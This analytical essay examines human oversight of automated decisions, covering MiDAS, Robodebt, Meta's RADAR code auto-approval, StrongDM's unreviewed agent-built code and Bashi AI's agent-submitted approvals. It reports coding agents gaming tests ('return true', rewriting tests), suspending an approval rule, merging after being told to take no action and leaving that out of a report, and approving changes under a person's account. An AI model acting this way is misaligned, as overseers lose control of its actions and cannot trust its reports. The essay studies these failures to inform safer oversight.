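The commonly cited 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from a first review in 2016. The agency rechecked 22,427 of the computer's findings and withdrew 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives fuller results, covering 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

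| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, final figures (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

The first two rows probably overlap. If the final count includes all of the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the computer's other findings, so 93% overstates the error rate for the whole group.

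The agency said that in most cases where it reversed a fraud finding, people had received benefits they should not have, but had not intended fraud. They might still owe the benefits, but not the penalty, which was usually much larger.

### Why this is not an experiment

If staff had cut the error rate from 85% to 44% on similar cases, they would have prevented about 16,500 of the computer's 34,200 wrong findings. But Michigan, unlike the car-loan company, did not assign its cases at random. Investigators may have received cases where an employer had complained or the claimant had replied, while the computer kept those where nobody had answered.

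This kind of sorting could produce the whole gap. Suppose findings against silent claimants are wrong 90% of the time and findings against those who reply are wrong 40% of the time, whether the computer or an investigator decides. If silent claimants make up 90% of the computer's cases and 8% of the investigators', the error rates would be exactly 85% for the computer and 44% for the investigators. Such a clean division is unlikely, since Davison's case reached the staff even though she didn't reply. Some of the gap is probably a real benefit of human involvement, but the figures can't show how much.

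The findings in which investigators had a part are better evidence of what the staff failed to prevent. Regardless of how the cases reached the investigators, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later withdrew 44% of these findings. According to its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had rechecked 14,454 findings with some staff involvement by May 2017 and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter.

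Excluding the findings that the agency reversed for this reason leaves about 9,500 findings and lowers the reversal rate from 47.5% to about 20%, which is still high for accusations of fraud. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new, which a caseworker could have done by phone the first time.

The agency withdrew any fraud finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers would not do. It may therefore have also reversed findings against some people who had hidden their earnings.

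### Who noticed, and how long it took

The judges who heard appeals were the first people known to have identified the fault. On 29 April 2014, seven months after the launch, Judge Winston Wheaton threw out a finding against a landscaping worker and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The worker had reported quitting his job, and the agency's own representative agreed that he had committed no fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which reprints a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes several such rulings. Some records were lost in the move from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS also could not read faxes, which the agency scanned into a separate archive that an employee could have checked.

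The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, more than 15 months after Wheaton's ruling. If the computer worked at a steady pace, it made about 27,700 more findings in that time, roughly 23,500 of them wrong. Wheaton had the information and authority to correct one case, but he could not stop the system.

Appeals were also a slow and limited source of warnings. People pursued appeals to a decision on only about 5,000 of the roughly 68,000 fraud findings from this period. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the appeals queue peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The audit found that judges upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals, compared with 21% of other appeals. People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, but a manager who checked these figures each month could still have seen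 that something was wrong with the findings.

The agency had less reason to look for errors than Knight Capital, whose fault cost the firm $10 million a minute, because MiDAS's mistakes brought money in. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund receiving penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

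### Courts and refunds

The agency stopped the automatic findings before any court ordered it to, and outside pressure then led to the review. In October 2015 the U.S. Department of Labor told every state, in *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015), that agency staff must make fraud findings because these require judging credibility and intent. Unlike Europe's rules on solely automated decisions, this requirement has no exceptions.

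The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* also limits what a state may conclude from a claimant's silence. A state may stop paying a claimant who ignores a request for information if it warned her of this, but it cannot treat her silence, or quarterly wages alone, as proof that earlier payments were wrong. In the example above, the woman would lose her next payment until she got in touch. She would notice this at once, and it is a much smaller harm than a $10,136 penalty.

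By May 2016 Michigan risked losing $100 million in federal funding if it did not re-examine the cases, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016). In early 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit and agreed to suspend collection and finish the review. That August it announced $20.8 million in refunds, shortly after dropping criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017)).

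Refunds did not compensate people for the months they went without their money. Grant Bauserman had protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It voided its findings against him on 30 September, three weeks after he sued. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people in his position could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state settled the case for $20 million that autumn.

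In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that two agency supervisors were immune from the claimants' suit. The court reasoned that the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed at several levels before the state took any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that these safeguards were inadequate. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The court described the safeguards accurately, but they depended on claimants reading messages from an agency they no longer dealt with.

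### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, but tax records covered a whole year. Before 2016, compliance officers investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. The government then began asking recipients to explain the discrepancies themselves, usually online. If someone did not reply or could not find old payslips, the system generally spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. Officers had handled about 20,000 cases a year, and the new scheme soon started about 20,000 a week.

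A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for these debts without new legislation. Tribunal members rejected such debts from 2017, but like Michigan's judges, they could help only the person whose case they were hearing. The department did not appeal, so no higher court examined the method and the scheme continued until late 2019. By then the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

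### The person, the rule or the volume

The strongest evidence suggests that the system's rules caused the errors. Averaging earnings accounts for most of the reversals, even where staff were involved, and treating a failure to respond as fraud would have produced wrong findings however quickly cases were processed. If Michigan had dropped both rules, MiDAS would have made far fewer mistakes, even without more caseworkers.

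The number of people the rules harmed depended on how many findings the agency made. The computer alone made about 60 a day, including weekends, and some concerned claims from as far back as 2007. If five caseworkers had each completed five cases a day instead, they would have made around 10,500 findings in the same 22 months. Even with an error rate of 85%, they would have wronged about 8,900 people, compared with roughly 34,200 for the computer. A much larger staff that handled all 40,195 cases with a 44% error rate would have wronged about 17,700. The small team would therefore have done less harm than the large one despite its higher error rate, though it would also have caught less real fraud.

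Staff limit the number of fraud findings partly because they work slowly and partly because they hesitate. CSG, a consulting company that advised Michigan before MiDAS was built, complained that employees were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh on claimants, and it recommended changing this culture. The reluctance may have let some dishonest claimants keep their money, but it also protected people when the evidence against them was weak, and the logic trees included no similar safeguard.

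CSG proposed that an examiner review each decision MiDAS suggested and need a manager's approval only to overrule it. This would have kept a person in every case but made accepting the suggestion much easier than overruling it. Many examiners would probably have accepted the suggestions, given the same rules, a penalty fund that grew with every fraud finding, and thousands of cases waiting.

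## Meta's automatic merging of low-risk code changes

At most large software companies, programmers have to wait for a colleague to read and approve their code changes. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has built a system that lets many changes through without this wait. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that it has merged more than 331,000 of them. This is fairly safe to try in software, because programmers can often undo a bad change within minutes.

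### What a reviewer does

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants to change how the checkout applies discount vouchers. She edits her own copy of the code and submits the differences for review. Most programmers call this submission a pull request, while Meta calls it a diff. Merging the change, which Meta calls landing, adds it to the code base that everyone shares.

Automatic tests then run the new code on cases with known answers. One test might check that a 10% voucher takes $5 off a $50 order. If nobody wrote a test for using two 50% vouchers on one order, the new code could give the goods away for free and still pass. A reviewer might ask what happens when a customer uses two vouchers, suggest a simpler design, or mention that another team is about to replace the whole checkout.

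This is prior approval, since the change waits until the reviewer accepts it. After the merge, Meta usually releases the change to a small part of its service first and then more widely, while engineers watch the logs for errors. If something goes wrong, they can revert, or undo, the change.

Many reviews are less thorough than this. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, studied one of its largest code bases. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) found in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that reviewers had approved over half of the changes without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Some of those changes probably needed no comment.

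Meta's reviewers also had far more code to read. In a year, the average change by a human programmer doubled in length and the number of changes per programmer rose by 51%, so each programmer submitted about three times as much code. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Reviewers looked at a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

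### How RADAR decides

Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), first sorts changes by who or what wrote them.

| Source of the change | What the source must show | Risk score and AI review | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that follows fixed rules | People have approved the program | Neither | None of individual changes |
| Program that uses an AI model to write each change | People have vetted its setup | Both | None required |
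| RACER, Meta's AI coding agent | A good record over 60 days | Both | None required |
| Human programmer | A suitable job and experience, and a team on call for problems | Both | After the merge, or none if the change passes stricter criteria |

A fixed-rule program might rename a function everywhere it appears. People check the program once and its changes then merge unread.

RACER works from runbooks, which are standard instructions for a task such as deleting unused code. RADAR accepts a runbook only if it has caused no production incidents (harmful faults in the live service) in the past 60 days, people have rarely reverted or rejected its changes, and it has enough merged changes to judge its record. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks, including certain ones that have caused incidents. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that RACER does not alter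 tests without human review.

Each runbook has a daily limit, which can be as high as 2,000 changes for those with good records. The limit restricts how much damage a runbook can do in a day. If a model update makes a runbook with a 2,000-change limit start deleting code that is still in use, it can make 2,000 of those deletions that day unless another check or a person intervenes first.

RADAR always excludes some changes, however safe they look. Human reviewers must check changes to open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (an American law on financial reporting), and code that requires additional reviews. For changes by human programmers, RADAR also excludes drafts, changes somebody has already rejected, and changes involving certain files or phrases.

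A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. RADAR admits the change only if this risk score falls within a percentile cut-off. By default, a change by a human programmer must be among the 5% with the lowest scores. In one part of Meta and its partner organisations, the cut-off is 50% for changes from trusted runbooks and 20% for those from other AI sources. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own cut-offs, and one has relaxed its cut-off for automated changes so much that the score effectively no longer excludes any.

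Next, a language model reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code or correcting comments, and for risks, such as a logic error or a security hole. It can accept the change only if every part falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. But a model that misunderstands a change may accept it without involving anyone.

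The change must also pass automatic checks, including its tests. AI-written changes then wait for a set period before they merge, and a person can still reject them. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it counts as supervision only if someone looks at the changes during that period. Adams and colleagues don't report how long the wait is or how often anyone rejects a change.

An automated change can therefore be written and merged without anyone reading it. A human programmer still decides whether to merge her own change immediately or wait for a reviewer. If the change meets RADAR's first set of criteria, a colleague reviews it after the merge. If it also meets a second, stricter set, no colleague has to review it. If she wrote it with an AI assistant, even she may not have read every line closely.

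### The results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at one third of the rate.

Both rates cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. Some of those presumably went to human reviewers and merged later. The gaps would still be large even if none of them ever merged. The rates for the merged changes alone would then be about 1.6 times as high, or roughly one half of the comparison rate for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents.

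The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was also 35% lower for changes that RADAR handled than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues report that the median time from submission to completion fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk cut-off from the 25th percentile to the 50th, and RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues write that safety remained stable, but they give incident and revert rates only for the whole period, not separately for before and after the cut-off was relaxed. If the risk score works, the newly admitted changes should have been somewhat riskier than those already allowed. Perhaps the added risk was too small to matter, or other improvements to RADAR hid it.

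### Why easy changes look safer

The risk score is meant to identify changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so the changes it selects should cause fewer incidents whether or not anyone reviews them. As an example, Adams and colleagues say such a score might catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging the riskiest 10% of all changes. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at six times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times the average, a 13.5-fold difference that would appear even if people reviewed every change. RADAR's other filters could widen the gap further.

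Selection can even hide harm from removing reviewers. In the invented example below, reviewers catch half of all faulty changes, easy or hard.

| | Easy changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty changes among them | 10 | 1,000 |
| Faulty changes merged if people review everything | 5 | 500 |
| Faulty changes merged if people review only the hard ones | 10 | 500 |

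When people stop reviewing the easy changes, the number of faults in them doubles. The unreviewed changes still look 50 times safer than the reviewed ones, because the company records one fault per 1,000 unreviewed changes and 50 per 1,000 reviewed changes.

The company might still be right to stop reviewing easy changes, because doing so raises the total number of missed faults by only 1%, from 505 to 510. If the reviewers use the time they save to catch 51% of the faults in hard changes instead of 50%, the total falls to 500. Meta's comparison could look the same whether the total rose or fell.

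Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. To measure the effect of removing reviewers, Meta could take changes that RADAR has approved, send a random half to human reviewers anyway, and compare the two halves. The car-loan company ran a similar random test.

### A closer comparison at Vercel

Vercel's figures come closer to such a test. A language model labels each code change as high or low risk, and low-risk changes can merge without a reviewer, though anyone can still ask for one. In the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, or 0.39%.

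Before the trial, Vercel reverted 1.7% of all changes. The low-risk changes that people reviewed during the trial were reverted about a quarter as often. People reviewed both groups, so sorting by risk could explain the whole gap, which is larger than Meta's threefold difference in reverts. But with only two reverts, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

The low-risk changes were not randomly assigned to the two groups either. Engineers may have asked for reviews of the changes that worried them, which would make the reviewed group look worse. Chance could also explain why both reverts were in the reviewed group, since two reverts placed at random among the 1,184 low-risk changes would both land there about 19% of the time. Review probably made little difference to these changes, but the trial was too small to show that it made none.

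One change during the trial caused an incident. The model had labelled it high risk, but a human reviewer read and approved it.

Phamous and colleagues also found signs that reviewers were using their time better. Large, high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have raised more concerns partly because the high-risk label led them to expect problems.

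Engineers also began merging more often in the evenings and at weekends, since they no longer had to wait for a colleague to be at work. A faulty change merged at those times may do harm for longer, because fewer people are around to notice it.

### What a reviewer would have caught

Adams and colleagues give more direct evidence in a footnote. Experts examined all the production incidents, and none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer would not have caught them. The incident rates do not address whether a reviewer would have caught the faults. The experts' judgment is somewhat persuasive because faults usually look more obvious in hindsight, so they would have been more likely to overestimate what a reviewer could catch.

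The strength of the finding depends on the number of incidents, which Adams and colleagues do not report. If there were ten, a reviewer who catches a quarter of such faults would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. With 100, the chance of missing them all would be practically zero.

The experts also considered only whether a reviewer would have spotted each fault. But review can also prevent faults from being written, because programmers take more care when they know a colleague will read their work. If programmers become careless about changes they expect RADAR to approve, an expert could not tell from the finished code.

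Review also spreads knowledge. The colleague who reads the voucher change learns how discounts work, and can fix them when the author is on holiday. Adams and colleagues think RADAR's benefits currently outweigh any loss of shared knowledge, because the changes it handles differ from those that people typically review. They refer to a network analysis but don't present it. They also warn that the balance may shift as Meta automates more reviews.

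Losing this knowledge would make repairs take longer when a fault later appears in code that nobody on duty has read, but it would not immediately increase reverts or incidents. Some of Vercel's teams still choose to review low-risk changes to collaborate and share knowledge. But 70% of the low-risk changes people chose to review received no comments, so it is hard to know how much anyone learned.

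### Approval by AI in other companies' tools

In early 2026, AI code review tools generally gave advice and left approval to people. When Anthropic launched its Code Review tool in March, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". By the end of the year, several widely available tools could approve changes themselves.

GitHub, the website where many programmers store and review code, lets a team require a certain number of approvals before a change can merge. Since September, an approval from its AI assistant, Copilot, can count towards that number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds new code.

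A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. If a team enables both features for the same changes, Copilot might write a change, review it and provide the required approval. The reviewing model might then share the coding agent's misunderstandings.

PyTorch, a popular open-source library for building AI models, adopted Meta's approach more directly. In May, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for its own version of RADAR, limited to maintainers who can already approve changes to the affected files. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the resulting system, GreenLight, now approves some of their changes. An experienced maintainer still writes or submits each change, so GreenLight replaces only the reviewer. But it also extends automatic approval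 to open-source code, which RADAR leaves to human reviewers.

Anthropic's Claude Ship, released in beta in November, uses three agents. One reviews the code, another fixes problems and failing tests, and the third approves changes where the team's policy allows. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* explains that a team can name the people who must approve riskier changes. The policy is a file in the code base. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the approving agent reads the version the team has already merged and applies the strictest rule that fits. A change therefore can't loosen the policy that governs its own approval. A team would still be wise to require a person's approval for any change to the policy file.

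Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode, in which Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that on the team that develops Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen, since twice as many merges with a 40% lower reverted share would mean 20% more reverts. The automated reviews were part of a broader review process, so these figures don't measure what happens without people.

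Smaller companies have built similar systems. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of changes in the company's two main code bases are approved with no human reviewer. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the first 500 changes approved by AI at Customer.io, a marketing software company, caused no production incidents. But if one in 200 such changes caused an incident, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 500.

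These tools also make it less clear who is responsible for a bad approval. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, points out that Copilot can't be fired and doesn't attend the meeting where a team discusses what went wrong. A company could hold the change's author responsible, or the administrator who allowed Copilot to approve that kind of change, but it would need to decide which beforehand.

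### Risky changes and reverts

StrongDM and Bashi AI merge code with no human decision, but Meta and Vercel still have people review changes that look risky. This protection depends on the software recognising those changes. Vercel's model labels 92% of security-related changes as high risk, and a separate rule requires human review for the most sensitive files. In Adams and colleagues' example of the risk score, it does not flag 40% of the changes that cause incidents.

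People can also intervene after the merge. If the faulty voucher code reaches 1% of customers and an engineer reverts it within ten minutes, the shop loses only a little stock. The engineer is an effective human checkpoint even though nobody reviewed the change. But the release must be gradual enough to give her time. At Intercom, a merged change reaches the live service in 12 minutes on average.

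A revert restores the old code but does not undo everything the new code did. It can't make a customer's password secret again once the software has published it, or recover deleted records that nobody backed up. A revert can also make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital. A person needs to review a change before release if it could do permanent damage as soon as it runs. RADAR's risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, not how hard the damage would be to repair.

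## Code merged with no human decision: StrongDM and Bashi AI

StrongDM, whose software controls who can use a company's computer systems, went further than Meta. It announced that it had dropped human review for everything its AI team builds. The rules at Bashi AI, a London startup, required a second person to approve every change, but an AI agent had submitted many of those approvals through the technical lead's account.

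### StrongDM's two rules

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and then its chief technology officer, started the company's AI team with two colleagues in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules, that humans must not write code and must not review it. McCarthy calls this arrangement a software factory, in which people write a specification and AI agents write the code, test it and revise it until it works. According to StrongDM, people only state what they want and correct the system as a whole.

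Earlier AI models could not work this way. An agent that introduces more faults than it fixes makes a program worse the longer it works, and McCarthy says that such programs eventually collapsed. He dates the change to October 2024, when a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 began to make programs better the longer it worked on them.

The agents still made little progress until the team added automatic tests, and then they started taking shortcuts. Suppose a function has to decide whether an employee may open the payroll folder, and its only test checks that the head of payroll can. An agent can pass the test by writing "return true", which gives every employee access. A human reviewer would probably notice this within seconds. If the team stores the test with the code, an agent can also rewrite the test to match whatever the code does.

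### What replaced the reviewer

McCarthy's team replaced many of its tests with scenarios, which are stories about what a user does from beginning to end. One might describe a contractor who finishes work on Friday and tries to open the payroll spreadsheet on Saturday. The team often keeps its scenarios outside the code base, where the coding agents cannot see them, much as machine-learning researchers set aside data to test a model after training. A language model then judges whether each run would have satisfied the user.

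The team also stopped treating success as pass or fail, partly because much of its software contains AI agents and may behave differently each time. Instead, it measures "satisfaction", the share of all scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user. For example, if the agents run 200 scenarios ten times each and the judge accepts 1,940 of the 2,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%.

That average can hide a serious fault. The 60 failures could be 60 scenarios that each failed once, or six that failed every time. If one of those six is the scenario in which the contractor can still read the payroll, 97% is a poor result for software that controls access. McCarthy doesn't give the team's scores or the score required for release.

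To run so many scenarios, the team built working copies of six outside services that its software connects to: Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies without exceeding usage limits or damaging anyone's real account. They can also test failures that would be dangerous on the live services.

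Coding agents built the copies too, largely from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created them, required each copy to work with the service's most popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use to connect to it. StrongDM's agents did not write those libraries, so this gave the team some independent evidence that the copies were accurate. But a copy can pass and still differ from the original. If the real service takes ten minutes to cancel a contractor's access and the copy does it at once, every scenario may succeed even though real contractors keep their access during the delay.

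### Willison's visit and the Stanford critique

The programmer and writer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025, when it was three months old. Its three members already had a working agent system, copies of half a dozen services, and many simulated users. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside team, which is expensive but very effective. The team was building security software, the last thing Willison would have expected anyone to make from unreviewed AI code.

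Willison also doubted the economics. McCarthy suggests that a team should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and says the methods would interest him far less at that price. At that rate, a team would spend $240,000 a year per engineer, enough to pay another engineer to read code, though one person could not read everything the agents produce.

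Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. Human testers are useful because they make different assumptions from the programmer, and two AI models may not. The hidden scenarios partly answer this objection. If a person has written that the contractor must lose access on Friday, the judging model only has to compare the result with that statement. The objection is stronger where the scenario leaves the model to decide what result is right, and strongest in cases nobody wrote a scenario for because nobody thought of them, which an attacker is likely to try.

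Hiding the scenarios may also become less effective over time. If the agents revise the code after each failure, they gradually learn what the scenarios contain. The team would need to keep adding new ones to prevent this.

If a customer asks how StrongDM built its software, the company can answer that agents wrote it, other agents tested it, and satisfaction exceeded the team's threshold. The customer can't do much with this answer because, as Stanford Law School points out, no industry standard defines a sufficient score. Software contracts still carry the same disclaimers as when engineers read every line. If unread code lets in an intruder, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller is liable.

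The critique's last concern is that engineers who stop reading code will lose the ability to repair it. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) describes one such case, in which Dex Horthy, co-founder of the software company HumanLayer, ran a fully automated factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to trace. This is a single case, and Horthy's factory may have lacked StrongDM's hidden scenarios, but it suggests that problems caused by not reading code can take months to appear.

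Osmani would leave code unread only where an automatic check is easy to run, fast and hard to fool. He mentions Horthy's nightly job, which fixes one kind of minor flaw and submits a change short enough to read. He would keep people reviewing login systems and billing, where a mistake can do serious harm and tests may miss it. By that rule, StrongDM's product was an especially bad choice for its experiment.

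Willison's habits have since moved towards StrongDM's. By May, he no longer reviewed every line that AI agents wrote for him, even in software that other people relied on. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (Willison, 2026), he compares the agents to another team in a large company, whose code he would use without reading unless it caused problems. The comparison makes him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each success will make him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

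In August, Willison (2026) wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to check a change. But when he and a colleague fixed security flaws in his database tool Datasette that September, one of them usually wrote the tests for a flaw and the other wrote the fix, so that two people looked at each problem. He seems to have become more selective about which code needs human attention, but he still includes security code.

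### The factory after February 2026

Delinea, another security company, agreed to buy StrongDM in January and completed the purchase on 5 March, soon after McCarthy described the factory in February. Delinea's announcement (2026) covers StrongDM's access controls in detail but does not mention the factory.

Two weeks later, Delinea and the security-key maker Yubico announced a product that returns a human decision to such factories. When an agent reaches a serious step, such as releasing new software, it must stop until a particular person approves the step with a physical key. Yubico (2026) calls this "human-gated deployment" and planned to offer it to early customers from the second quarter of 2026. The product restores human approval before a release but doesn't require anyone to read the code.

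McCarthy has left to start a company called Diffusion. His speaker page on the conference website Sched says he builds software factories for "high-consequence settings". A company of that name, presumably his, says it offers to help large enterprises build their own factories with "clear ownership" and "risk controls".

None of this shows whether the original factory worked well. McCarthy's account has no figures for security flaws or incidents in the finished software, so StrongDM's results can't be compared even roughly with those of Meta's RADAR.

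### Bashi AI: approvals through the lead's account

Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts reports for credit funds. Its engineering team has three people: a technical lead, Adam Manji, and two engineers. In autumn 2026 they were preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data. Bashi AI had chosen to offer two-person approval of each code change as evidence that it controls what goes into its product, although the audit does not require such approval.

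In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the 786 changes the team merged in the twelve weeks to 16 October. Agents appear to have contributed to about 657 of them, judging by explicit labels or the account that opened each change. Manji ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code at once. Some wrote code, one reviewed changes and relayed approvals, and another merged the changes. They all used his GitHub account, because no agent had its own.

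Suppose an engineer's agent writes a change and submits it under the engineer's name. Manji's reviewing agent reads it, confirms that the tests passed, and submits an approval under Manji's name. GitHub now shows a change written by one person and approved by another, although neither of them may have read it.

From 3 October, a change could enter the main code base only if it passed the tests and an account other than the author's approved it. All 263 merges from that date, excluding routine bot updates, met both conditions.

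| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the change | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's, with an agent submitting the approval | An engineer's | 71 |

The 71 merges in the last row, 27% of the total, had no other valid approval. Manji also found that his account had approved 86 of the engineers' changes since 28 September, when the team began working under the rule. An agent had submitted all 86 approvals.

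### Why nobody can tell who decided

An approval on GitHub records an account, a version of the code, a verdict and a time. Sometimes Manji made the decision himself and told an agent to submit it. At other times he left the decision to an agent instructed to look for faults. Both produce the same record, and he kept no notes of which decisions were his.

The agents' saved transcripts record which session submitted an approval and what it found when it reviewed the code, but not whether Manji had read the change. Anywhere from none to all 71 of these merges could therefore have gone ahead without a human decision, and nobody can now work out how many did.

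The other 192 merges are uncertain too. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer told him that agents draft the reviews posted under the engineer's name. That engineer checks the agents' findings and decides what to post, so for these approvals there is at least a person's account of how they were made.

An auditor would have had no reason to suspect any of this. A random sample of 25 of the 263 merges would include about seven of the 71 on average, and each would look like an ordinary approval by the technical lead. Manji could identify them only because he still had the transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days. If he had begun two months later, he could not have told them apart from approvals he had typed himself.

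### How the gaps in enforcement came to light

GitHub can block a merge that breaks a team's rules, but only on branches (separate lines of development) that the team protects, and only while the protection is on. Manji therefore used GitHub's records to check, for every merge, whether someone other than the author had approved the exact version merged and whether the required tests had passed on that version before the merge. When a merge failed either check, he looked for the reason in the transcripts and the team's own log.

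| Period | Merges | Merges that met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 27 September, before the team worked under the rule | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, into the main code base | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 of the 18 exceptions occurred because agents had briefly suspended the rule, mostly during urgent security work. Most of these changes later received approval, but four never did. Four merges also went through without a passing test because a script had read the wrong status, and the log recorded them as passed.

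The six exceptions after 3 October came from a single command. An agent merged seven linked changes in 58 seconds on branches that Bashi AI had chosen not to protect, six of them before their tests had started. The tests later passed, and an engineer approved the combined change before it entered the main code base. The merges broke no rule, but GitHub attributes all seven to Manji.

Recomputing the rule is a good way to find missing approvals, and other teams could do it automatically every night. But it doesn't show whether a person decided to give an approval, and all 71 agent-submitted approvals passed the check.

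Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents either. In August, an agent merged two changes after Manji had told it to do research and take no action. It left the merges out of its report, and he learned of them only from a routine query. Manji and his agents later wrote 45 standing corrections for future sessions to read, but software fully enforced only three of them.

Duncan Grazier had the same problem while building a set of apps called Whelk with AI agents and no human colleagues. In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) reports that on 24 September an agent broke his written rule against merging. Four days later he changed the server's permissions so that agents could not merge, and none has done so since. The project received 2,364 commits (saved sets of changes) in its first 108 days, or about 22 a day. Work now waits for him, and he limits the project's pace to what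 he can read carefully.

### What the engineers said review was good for

Manji asked the two engineers what they did when they reviewed a change. Asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, the first rated their agreement three out of five and the second rated it four. The first engineer leaves most of the line-by-line reading to agents and decides whether to block a change and what needs following up.

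Both engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something other than the code. The first engineer ran one test five times and saw it fail three times, although the official run had passed "by luck". The author fixed the problem before the merge. The second engineer values trying extreme inputs, and said review added little when it meant only reading the change, "like a model would".

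This suggests that a person who repeats the agents' work adds little, while one who brings in real data or asks what the customer needs adds more. StrongDM tries to get that kind of outside evidence from hidden scenarios instead of a reviewer. But the sample is only two engineers, who were answering their own manager and might have been reluctant to admit to careless reviews.

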